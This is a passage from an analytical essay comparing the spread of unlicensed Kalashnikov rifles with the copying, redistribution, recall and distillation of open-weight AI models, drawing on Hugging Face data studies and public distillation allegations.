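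According to another Russian-sourced figure, about half of all the AK-type rifles made by 2009 were unlicensed. This and the 90 per cent claim could both be true, because this figure covers every rifle made since the 1940s and not one year's output. But its meaning seems to have changed in the same way. Isachenkov's article from October 2009 describes about half of 100 million rifles as "genuine", meaning that Russia made them. In Petosevic's account, the other half have become "counterfeit", made without licences or patents. Foreign factories made a great many of those rifles while their Soviet licences were still valid. If half of all Kalashnikovs were made abroad, then fewer than half were unlicensed, and the missing production records make it impossible to say how many fewer.

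TASS's *Russian weapons were illegally copied 500 times abroad over 17 years* gives a more recent count, from the Russian state corporation Rostec in December 2019. It can't be used to update the Survey's 33 unlicensed cases because it covers everything from aircraft engines to air-defence systems.

Production with Russia's consent has meanwhile grown. A factory in Korwa, India, is making 600,000 AK-203s for the Indian army, and in August 2026 it expected to deliver them almost a year early, according to *В Индии выпустили первый "Автомат Калашникова" из местных деталей* (Герцен, 2026). Anyone using the 90 per cent figure today would need to account for those rifles.

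### Who did the copying

Governments backed most of the unlicensed production. Zastava worked for the Yugoslav state, and Tito personally found the samples. Kazanlak was a state arsenal when it learned to make the rifle, and a state factory makes the Type 81 in Bangladesh. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that unlicensed makers of Russian weapons often use Soviet-era plants in China and the former Warsaw Pact countries, so Russia is complaining partly about factories that Moscow helped set up.

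Jenzen-Jones notes that small companies have also made AK-type rifles for their home markets and that some makers have built them by hand. No figure for their combined output seems to exist, but these workshops probably account for little of a total in the tens of millions, since a single state factory in Bulgaria made a million by 1982.

Far more countries have the rifle than have ever made it. *AK-47 / AKM*, an entry in the weapons guide of the German research institute BICC, lists it in 122 countries, while Onokoy counts at least 33 that have produced it. Most of the armies and rebel groups that carry Kalashnikovs got them from another country's factory rather than copying the design.

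## How released model weights are copied and passed on

Zastava took about five years to copy the Kalashnikov. Copying an open-weight model takes only a download, and the copy is exact.

Most open-weight models first appear on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. A developer uploads the weights with a licence and a model card, which describes the model and how to use it. Other users then fine-tune the model, merge it with another, or compress it by storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some remove its safeguards. These users upload their versions under their own accounts, sometimes on other sites as well, and programmers build applications on whichever version suits them.

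### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how models are modified and passed on, using Hugging Face's records for 1.86 million models. Anyone who uploads a derivative model (one made by altering, merging or further training an existing model) can name its parent, and the paper joins these links into family trees.

IBM's Granite 3.1 has a fairly small family tree of 147 models, made up of IBM's own and 146 derivatives, many of them by outsiders. Eighteen derivatives came directly from IBM's model. Five of these were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, but their lines already brought the family to five generations. The deepest lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

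Long chains like that are unusual. Many of the families are wide and shallow because people mostly work from the original model rather than from one another's versions. This makes sense when the original is as easy to get as any copy. A rifle factory, by contrast, has to copy whatever it can get, as Iran did with China's CQ.

The ten largest families also grew along an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. If that pattern holds, most copying of a given model happens in one burst. Kalashnikov production has lasted more than seventy years, but Hugging Face is too young for a comparison over a similar period.

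A model's documentation and licence terms survive copying less well than its weights do. On average, a parent model's card is about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30 per cent of derivative models have a card whose wording shows that software wrote it. In about 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent-child pairs with a recorded licence, the child's licence differed from the parent's, and the changes were mostly towards more permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes the model on to include the licence and its list of forbidden uses. When a Gemma derivative has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has any such requirement. Someone who obtains a model a few derivatives later can therefore be unaware that its original owner attached conditions, which may or may not be legally enforceable.

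Laufer and colleagues could only count relationships between models that uploaders had logged. They also treated the different sizes of one developer's model as separate families. Both make the families look smaller than they are. Uploaders who ignore a licence probably have less reason than most to name the parent model.

### What people download

A family tree shows what people have made from a model but not how many people wanted it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had better evidence of demand because four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face and could use its internal logs. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. To keep automated downloads from inflating the figures, they counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

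They also hired people to check by hand where the most popular models came from. This smaller sample of 2,875 models accounts for about half of all downloads. Within the sample, fine-tuned models received 21 per cent of downloads, models given a further round of general training received 16 per cent, and compressed copies received 4 per cent. About 7 per cent went to models that people had altered at least twice.

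The 4 per cent figure for compressed copies understates recent use because it averages over five years in which the practice was mostly new. Compressed models accounted for 1.1 per cent of the sample's downloads in 2023, 3.8 per cent in 2024 and 12.2 per cent in 2025. From 2023 to 2025 the mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters (individual weights) to 20.8 billion, so more people needed a smaller version. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so a minority of users downloading very large models must account for most of the growth.

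Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models into convenient formats received over 22 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, counting only models less than a year old. This suggests that a large share of people now get their models from someone other than the developer. The figure for compression is lower, but it covers a different period and set of models, and not all repackaging is compression.

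Download counts are a poor measure of use. Some are too high because of automatic tests. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small, old Meta model every time its programmers run their tests. For much of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues therefore ignored downloads of models more than a year old, which must also have excluded some real use of old models.

Other download counts are far too low. A hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Hugging Face cannot see copies that people pass on through other websites or on a disk. The data also covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected it, so it leaves out models their owners had deleted, along with all their past downloads. This is a serious gap for anyone studying whether recalls work.

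### The people who repackage models

The most detailed evidence on redistributors, who repackage and re-upload other people's models, is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers only models whose safeguards had been removed. The researchers searched Hugging Face for such models posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort these, and it classified 30 per cent as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 altered models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per altered model.

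The copies behind that average are very unevenly distributed. Other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to just under two.

The people who alter models are mostly not the ones who redistribute them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24 per cent of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61 per cent) had published a single model. Redistribution was much more concentrated. Three accounts were responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies, and the largest alone for 36 per cent. The largest runs a partly automated service and takes requests from the public, who have opened about 3,000 discussions to ask for models or comment on them. The owner of the third account, a student, says he belongs to the same team as the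 largest, so the three accounts may be two operations.

None of them seems to coordinate with the producers. They take public models and convert the ones people ask for. The student has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, apparently without the help or permission that a Soviet licensee needed.

The study counts repositories (the folders in which people post files) rather than distinct models, so two accounts that posted the same compressed version count twice. GPT-5 sorted everything in one pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand to see how often it was wrong. The study also left out private collections and ModelScope, a large Chinese site. A few accounts probably do dominate, because their lead is so large, but the exact ratio of copies to originals is much less certain.

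10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended these models. GPT-5 classed a quarter of them as malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Their documentation mentioned Ollama, a service for easily downloading and running models on one's own computer, in 43 per cent of cases, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 per cent. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began months before a surge in the supply of altered models and coincided with improvements to Ollama. This is only a correlation, and people were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, but it fits the idea that programmers use the copy that is easiest to install and that an unconverted file on Hugging Face reaches far fewer of them.

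### Attempts at recall

Developers have occasionally tried to take a model back, and what happened next is the nearest thing to an experiment on whether they can.

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts how, a week later, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to one another, so no central website has to hold it. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for them to be removed.

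One of those requests, a copyright notice that Meta (2023) sent to GitHub on 20 March, is still public. It named a single repository, but other users had already copied that repository many times. Meta's agent alleged that most of the copies also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. The notice could not remove files from people's own computers, and with BitTorrent there was no company to send a notice to.

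In June two US senators complained to Mark Zuckerberg that the leak had made the model available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The next month Meta released Llama 2, a better model, for anyone to download. Few people would go looking for the leaked model after that, so nobody knows how well the leaked copies would have lasted if Meta had kept pursuing them for years.

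Microsoft tried to recall WizardLM-2 much faster. Its researchers published the model in April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In a post quoted by Android Authority, they explained that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also downloaded it and was already offering it to customers. OctoAI then published results for the test Microsoft had missed, in *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b*.

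Microsoft recalled WizardLM-2 within a few hours, about as quickly as a recall can reasonably happen, but too late to stop copies from spreading. However, people had been waiting for this model. It was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a new and popular model from Mistral, and hosting companies were racing to offer every variant. Microsoft did not control Mixtral itself, so even a perfect recall would have removed only its own researchers' changes.

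The third case involved actual misuse. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four voices. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). It didn't describe the uses, but the same page warns of impersonation and fraud.

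Microsoft also withdrew the weights of the largest version, but another user had already posted a copy. *vibevoice-models*, the description of a later mirror on Hugging Face, dates that copy to 4 September, one day before the withdrawal. The timing is a little uncertain, because Microsoft may have taken everything down on the 4th and put part of it back the next day. In either case, the user had the file before Microsoft removed it. The later mirror took its copy of the large model from that user's upload, not from Microsoft.

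According to the mirror's owner, Microsoft's protections are built into the weights and so survive in the copy. They include a spoken notice that AI generated the audio, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. The claim about the log can't be right for people who run the model themselves, because a file of weights on their own computer doesn't send Microsoft a record of their requests.

Calling VibeVoice a failed recall leaves out that Microsoft withdrew only part of the model family. Microsoft stopped distributing the code and the largest model, so people who wanted either had to rely on strangers' copies, which probably deterred casual users somewhat. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* page on Hugging Face still offered a smaller version, with about 35,000 downloads, a figure that on this site normally covers the past 30 days.

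Platforms also remove models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November 2026 that the site had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. In July it had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. This is weak evidence about recalls, because Hugging Face hadn't removed the remaining models, so no one had to act to keep them available.

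The loss of a large redistributor would be a better test. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the second-largest account in its study disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published, 11 per cent of the total. It isn't clear whether the site or the owner deleted them. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so some of the 936 may no longer exist anywhere.

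These cases almost certainly make recall look less effective than it is. WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice made news because copies remained available after the recalls. When a developer quietly deletes a model that nobody else has saved, the deletion goes unreported, and Hugging Face's historical data leaves out deleted models, so no one can say what share of recalls fail.

Still, the missing cases are mostly the least important, because a model that nobody copied was unlikely to do much harm or good. Developers would most want to take back their capable and popular models, and people copy those within hours.

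### How many copies matter

Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues excluded roughly a million of the site's 1.88 million models because each had fewer than 200 downloads. Together, the excluded models accounted for only 2.4 per cent of all downloads. The 2,875 models they checked by hand, about 0.15 per cent of all models, accounted for half of all downloads.

Model use in applications is even more concentrated. In *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked 2.56 million models on Hugging Face in February 2026 for links to Spaces, the small public applications hosted on the site. Only 2.24 per cent of the models appeared in a Space, and the top tenth of those accounted for 79.8 per cent of the links.

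Wang and colleagues also found 741,419 links between models and other models built on them. A model that others build on does not necessarily appear in an application, but among models with many downloads or likes, 81 per cent of those built on most appeared in a Space, compared with 6.3 per cent of those nobody had built on. Over 90 per cent of the links between models and applications in recent years joined different accounts, so most do not come from developers showing off their own work.

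The 2.24 per cent is a low estimate of real use, because most Spaces don't list their models in a form the researchers could read, and a company that runs a model inside its own product has no reason to build a Space. Even so, counting uploads greatly overstates how far AI has spread.

For irreversibility, though, the unused copies do count. One surviving file is enough to restart the distribution of a model, as VibeVoice showed.

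### The few places that copies pass through

Anyone can copy a model, but most people get theirs from Hugging Face or a service such as Ollama, often in a version made by one of a few redistributors. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply of altered models and argues that changes there would affect more of the supply than acting against individual producers would. That seems right in the short run, and it is why regulators look at platforms.

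Chinese models make up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*, while the American chipmaker Nvidia has moved to buy the platform. Soviet licensing had no comparable distributor, based in a rival country and carrying every producer's rifles. A government that wanted Kalashnikovs dealt with Moscow or Beijing.

The rifle trade also depended on a few big suppliers, but closing a factory ends its production until someone builds another. If the busiest redistributor of models stopped, every copy already downloaded would still work, and about a thousand other accounts already redistribute models, though they might be slower and less reliable for a while. Hugging Face would be harder to replace because many people look there first and a lot of software downloads models from it automatically.

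*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only archive that shares models over BitTorrent and gives members extra credit for keeping the only copy of a model. At the end of November 2026, its public catalogue held 33 entries totalling about 936 gigabytes. Thirty of the entries were from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each file matched the original's size and digital fingerprint. This check can show that a copied model is identical to the original, which no inspection could show for a copied rifle.

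The archive holds 33 models, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million. All 33 original repositories were still on Hugging Face and open to anyone, so the archive has not yet had to replace any of them. If Hugging Face began removing popular models in large numbers, more people would presumably join archives like this one, so the archives' current size is a poor guide to how much they could hold.

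BitTorrent doesn't guarantee permanence either, despite the title of Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*. A file stays available only while somebody keeps sharing it. llama.garden, another listing of this kind, has a form for reporting models that nobody is sharing anymore. An unpopular model can become unavailable this way without any developer or government asking for its removal.

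## What a copy costs, and what its holder still needs

Most Kalashnikov owners had to keep finding cartridges and could not make another rifle. The holder of a model file likewise needs computing power to run it and could not train the next version.

### Product, factory and know-how

A country or company that acquires a technology may get the product, the means of making it, or the know-how to make it well and improve it. The Small Arms Survey describes how arms makers supply these separately. A licensor can sell machines or supply a "turn-key" plant that already runs to an agreed standard. It can share know-how on paper, as drawings and parts lists, or in person, by letting foreign engineers watch a production line and ask questions.

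| | Rifle | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The rifle | The weights |
| Means of production | Factory, machine tools, steel | Computing cluster, training code, training data |
| Know-how | Drawings, permitted variation in each part, experienced engineers | Training methods, lessons from failed runs, experienced researchers |

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the finished model. Training a successor would take a cluster of thousands of linked chips, a great deal of data and people who have trained such models before. Frontier training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The research group Epoch AI expects them to pass $1 billion by 2027.

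Know-how can also spread without the product. Microsoft AI (2026) published a detailed technical report on how it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter model. A laboratory with its own cluster can learn from the report, but it is of little use to a hobbyist with a downloaded model.

The scheme fits models less well than rifles, because a model can help to make other models. It can write training code, produce practice problems and grade the answers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that Alibaba used Anthropic's model Claude to build parts of its training infrastructure and to research new model designs. So a weight file is also something like a machine tool, and more capable models are better tools, but the holder still needs a computing cluster to train a new model.

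### What a licence buys

The Bulgarian factory that won the Iraqi contract in 2003 charged about $65 a rifle. A licence to produce Kalashnikovs cost about $6 million to $10 million, according to the Small Arms Survey. Spread over 100,000 rifles, the licence adds $60 to $100 to the cost of each, on top of steel and labour. A government could have bought 100,000 finished rifles at the Bulgarian price for $6.5 million, roughly the cost of the licence alone. Spread over a million rifles, the licence adds only $6 to $10 each.

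A government that just wants cheap rifles should therefore buy them, and one that wants cheap production could copy the design, as Yugoslavia did. India did neither when it signed a contract in December 2021 for 601,427 AK-203s, a modern AK-type rifle, to be made in India. The contract was worth about $693 million, or roughly $1,150 a rifle. Four months earlier, India's air force had reportedly ordered 70,000 directly from Russia for about $41 million, or $580 each. The two contracts may not cover the same things, but by 2020 producing every part in India was already expected to make the first local rifles 20 to 25 per cent more expensive than imports.

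For the extra money India got a factory and a lot of help. By mid-2024 Russia had handed over 90,000 pages of technical documents, and Indian engineers had to convert the Russian military standards in them to Indian ones. They also had to master 120 manufacturing processes and find local replacements for 1,600 Russian precision gauges, used to check whether a part is close enough to the right size. Zastava's engineers had lacked this kind of information.

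Even so, progress was slow. Production began in January 2023, with Russia supplying most of the parts, and the joint venture missed its target of making the whole rifle from Indian parts by the end of 2025. The first all-Indian rifle passed its initial firing trials in late August 2026. Zastava took about five years to get from samples to a prototype without a licence, so a licence doesn't necessarily save much time. But the licence did give the Indian army about 55,000 usable rifles while the factory's workers were still learning, and it put Russian experts on site to check their work.

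Venezuela also started with finished rifles. According to Space War's *Venezuela's Kalashnikovs*, it bought 100,000 AK-103s and then paid for a licence, the manufacturing technology, a rifle plant and a cartridge plant. The Small Arms Survey lists the usual motives for such deals: self-reliance, jobs and a supply that doesn't depend on imports. It also notes that a buyer avoids the risk of developing a new weapon, because the design is already proven.

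The AI equivalent would be a developer that sent its training code, data and some of its engineers along with the weights. Open-weight releases rarely come close to that.

### What it takes to run a model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. That is eight trillion bits, which take about 2.2 hours to download at one gigabit per second.

Running the model is the expensive part. To answer at a useful speed, the computer has to keep the weights in the fast memory of its accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. One common accelerator, Nvidia's H200, has 141 gigabytes of this memory. The model needs eight of them, because seven hold only 987 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. Eight hold 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the working memory that each conversation uses.

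Most people would rent those eight accelerators. Prices vary by provider and change quickly, but at an illustrative $3 an hour each, the set costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use. Ignoring inflation, less than three hours of rental would cost as much as one of the Bulgarian rifles.

A small model costs far less to run. One with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up four gigabytes. It downloads in about half a minute and runs on an ordinary laptop, where the only further expense is electricity. It is also much less capable, so the models that worry governments are mostly larger and more expensive to run.

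Compression narrows the difference. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes, which would just fit on four accelerators, and the rental cost falls to $12 an hour. The compressed copy loses some accuracy, and heavier compression usually loses more.

The design of recent models also reduces the arithmetic needed to run them. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, all of which the computer must store, but it uses only 35 billion of them at each step. A user willing to wait longer can keep most of such a model in ordinary computer memory, which is slower than an accelerator's memory but costs less.

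The same amount of computing also tends to get cheaper over time. If rental prices fell by 30 per cent a year, the $24 hour would cost about $4 after five years. That rate isn't guaranteed, since a chip shortage can push prices up for a while. But the file doesn't change, so individuals may later be able to run a model that only companies can afford to run when it comes out. A Kalashnikov's running costs have no comparable tendency to fall, because every shot needs the same amount of brass, lead and powder.

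### Ammunition and computing power

Cartridges are easy to get partly because they are easy to make. According to the Small Arms Survey, they are so simple that a licence could cost more than developing one's own, and large manufacturers will sell the machinery to unlicensed producers. Even so, countries can take a long time to become self-sufficient. Venezuela's Russian supplier planned to start building the cartridge plant at the end of 2007. Rostec completed the first phase only in 2025, according to ASDNews' *Rostec Launches a Cartridge Factory for the Kalashnikov Assault Rifles in Venezuela* (2025). The plant can make up to 70 million cartridges a year, or 700 for each of the first 100,000 rifles.

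Far fewer companies make advanced accelerators than make ammunition, and governments can restrict their sale. But accelerators last for years and can serve one user after another, so a company cut off from new chips can keep running its models on the old ones. An army cut off from ammunition may run short within weeks, because each cartridge works only once.

Cartridges are also hard to trace. Many carry a stamp that helps investigators identify the factory, but not who resold the cartridge or who fired it. A cloud company, by contrast, has the customer's account, a payment record and a log of when the customer used its machines.

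These records are of limited use. CNAS points out that cloud companies market their services as private, and that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' requests and answers with the developers of the models it hosts. Customers can also lie about who they are, and someone who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no record with a cloud company.

In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) treats computing as a point of control. He argues that people who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. But he also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans because the weights spread worldwide within minutes.

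MacCarthy is probably right about companies that want to build a product on a very large model. His argument is much weaker for small models and for anyone who owns a suitable server, since BitTorrent copies don't depend on Hugging Face. He accepts that foreign data centres are out of reach and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

A shortage of ammunition or computing power does more to limit the scale of what someone can do than to prevent it entirely. A few cartridges are enough for a murder, though an army needs millions. Similarly, serving a trillion-parameter model to a million people takes a great many accelerators, but one person with a dangerous question may need only eight for an hour. A shortage of computing power would therefore hinder mass fraud or a large cyber campaign, which require running the model for many hours, more than it would hinder someone who wants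 a single piece of advice.

### Distillation as reverse engineering

A company that can't get a rival's weights can still distil the rival's model. According to CNAS, the company can use the model's answers as new training examples or as demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning. It can also have the rival's stronger model clean up its existing data or grade its own model's attempts at hard problems.

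The distiller works from samples, as Zastava did, but the technique is ordinary. Developers distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

A distiller has the big advantage of being able to request samples on any subject until the model's owner notices, whereas Zastava had to wait for rifles to reach it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

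That report, from 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and given figures for five. The periods differ, so daily averages are fairer to compare.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
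|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the alleged conduct goes beyond distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. This would be like an arms factory putting its own stamp on rifles made by someone else.

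In an advisory issued on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those firms develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

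China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. It said that models everywhere learn from one another, that American companies do it too, and that China would retaliate against any measures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American firms in July of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

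Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The case against Kimi K3 looked weak at first. When the White House accused Moonshot in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used his company's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). The later disclosures are much more detailed, and it seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, though that alone wouldn't show how much it helped.

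### How much ability distillation transfers

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small controlled test in which a Meta model with three billion parameters was trained on worked solutions from commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.4 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the worked solutions.

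On the harder MATH problems, the same training brought the model to between 12 and 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent from training on questions and answers alone, so the worked solutions added only about one to five points. Part of the GSM8K gain may also come from the model learning to write out its steps, rather than from new mathematical ability. A large laboratory starts with a much stronger model, which could probably learn more from the same material, so these numbers don't apply directly to Kimi or Qwen.

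According to CNAS, the decisive test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the laboratories can do this, because it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts don't have. CNAS instead infers a large effect partly from the firms' effort, since spending so much on something that didn't work would be a strange mistake.

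CNAS's argument also relies on the volume of data. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Epoch AI estimates that the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model came to about 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's total would be roughly 8 to 21 times that, whereas CNAS says that even a third would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek, one of the three companies involved, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, or 1 per cent, which at the same number of tokens per exchange would be less than the R1 set.

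Developers who work on open models tend to put the effect of distillation lower. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, says that a model fine-tuned on distilled answers still needs a great deal of work before it gets near Kimi K3. A developer at the AI company Zyphra similarly says in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for its successes. The same developer says laboratories distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than hiring experts to write examples. If so, their heavy use of distillation is weak evidence that they depend on it.

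The benefit of distillation probably varies a lot by subject. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that a laboratory can gain a great deal where it has no training process of its own, but that much other distillation is routine data processing. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. It gives no figures, so the finding is hard to weigh against the sceptics' experience.

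The US agencies alleged that Moonshot took a significant amount of training data from Claude Fable 5, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have contributed to Kimi K3's training. Anthropic's September report mostly concerns its Opus models, which fits Lambert's view better, though Opus could have contributed instead.

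Copying can bring a laboratory close to the leader without putting it ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a laboratory with less computing power can overtake the leader only with better methods and data of its own. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described distilled models as falling short of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disagrees in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If he is right, Zhipu must have added something, either through its own training or by learning from several models at once.

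The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. Distillation and good engineering could each partly explain why the gap is so short. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling anyone else's model, and the model scored 97 per cent on AIME 2025, a set of difficult competition maths problems. A laboratory can evidently train a strong model without distillation, though Microsoft has far more computing power than most of the accused laboratories.

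A distilled model also doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, according to Anthropic. The new developer has to add its own.

The owner of a closed model can reduce how many samples distillers collect from it. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its new defences cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That is the company's own figure, and distillers have adapted to earlier defences. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit collection this way, because any laboratory can run its own copy and generate as many samples as it can pay to compute.

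## What the original owner can enforce after release

Izhmash did not patent the Kalashnikov until 1997, about fifty years after it was designed. The Soviet Union had managed without patents because it dealt with its licensees government to government. After it collapsed, Russia's army bought fewer weapons and the arms factories came to depend on exports. Abroad, they had to compete with cheap cold-war surplus and with new rifles from their former licensees. According to Small Arms Survey, Rosoboronexport, the state arms-trading company, then went through the old Soviet licences and began to claim rights on behalf of Russian manufacturers.

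### The 1997 patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling a new invention for a limited number of years in the country that granted it. By 1997 soldiers had carried the AK-47 for nearly half a century, so the original rifle was no longer new and nobody could patent it. Izhmash could patent only its own later modifications. A factory that kept making the rifle it had learned to make in the 1950s or 1960s did not infringe a patent.

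Each country also grants and enforces its own patents. Izhmash obtained protection in 14 countries, through eleven national patents and a Eurasian one that covers Belarus, Tajikistan and Russia. The 14 included China, Hungary, Poland and Romania, which all make AK-type rifles. Izhmash's application in Bulgaria, where Russia had its most public dispute, was still pending when the Small Arms Survey wrote about it in 2007.

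Patents usually last twenty years, so the earliest of these would have expired in about 2017. After that, anyone could use even the modifications they covered.

The patents may not have been worth much while they lasted. In December 2019 Yevgeny Livadny, who runs intellectual-property projects at Rostec, said Russia had nothing to take to court when it caught someone copying its weapons. According to TASS, he blamed the Defence Ministry and the arms companies for never registering patents abroad, while Western firms such as Raytheon and BAE Systems had up to 5,000.

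Livadny's claim contradicts Izhmash's list of 14 countries. He may not have been thinking of rifles, since his examples were mostly aircraft and air-defence systems, or the rifle patents may have lapsed by then. Either way, there is little sign that Izhmash ever used a foreign patent to close a production line.

### Royalties but no veto

Russia therefore had to rely on the Soviet-era agreements and on diplomacy. It opened talks with former licensees, including all of those in Eastern Europe. They generally agreed to pay royalties but refused to ask for Russia's permission before exporting. Russia sells the same kind of rifle, so a veto would have let a competitor decide which contracts they could accept. For example, Russia could have blocked the Bulgarian sale to Iraq in 2003.

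This was a sensible commercial position, but the veto was the only part of the old licences that concerned where the rifles went. A royalty makes each rifle slightly more expensive and sends some money to Moscow, but the factory can still sell to the same customers.

Russia argued that the licences had expired, which would mean that the factories were producing without permission. It also argued that the factories were breaking the export conditions in the same agreements. Both can be true only if the export conditions outlasted the permission to manufacture. They may have, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the agreements.

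By 2009 Rosoboronexport's chief, Anatoly Isaikin, counted about 30 foreign manufacturers. Associated Press' *Russia To Defend AK-47 Assault Rifle Copyright* reported that China and the Eastern European makers were ready to respect Russian rights, but only under deals between governments. ("Copyright" is the wrong word, since it protects texts, pictures, code and the like, not how a machine works.) Isaikin wouldn't say how long a deal with China might take, and there was little reason to expect one soon, since China had recently started making unlicensed copies of a Russian fighter jet.

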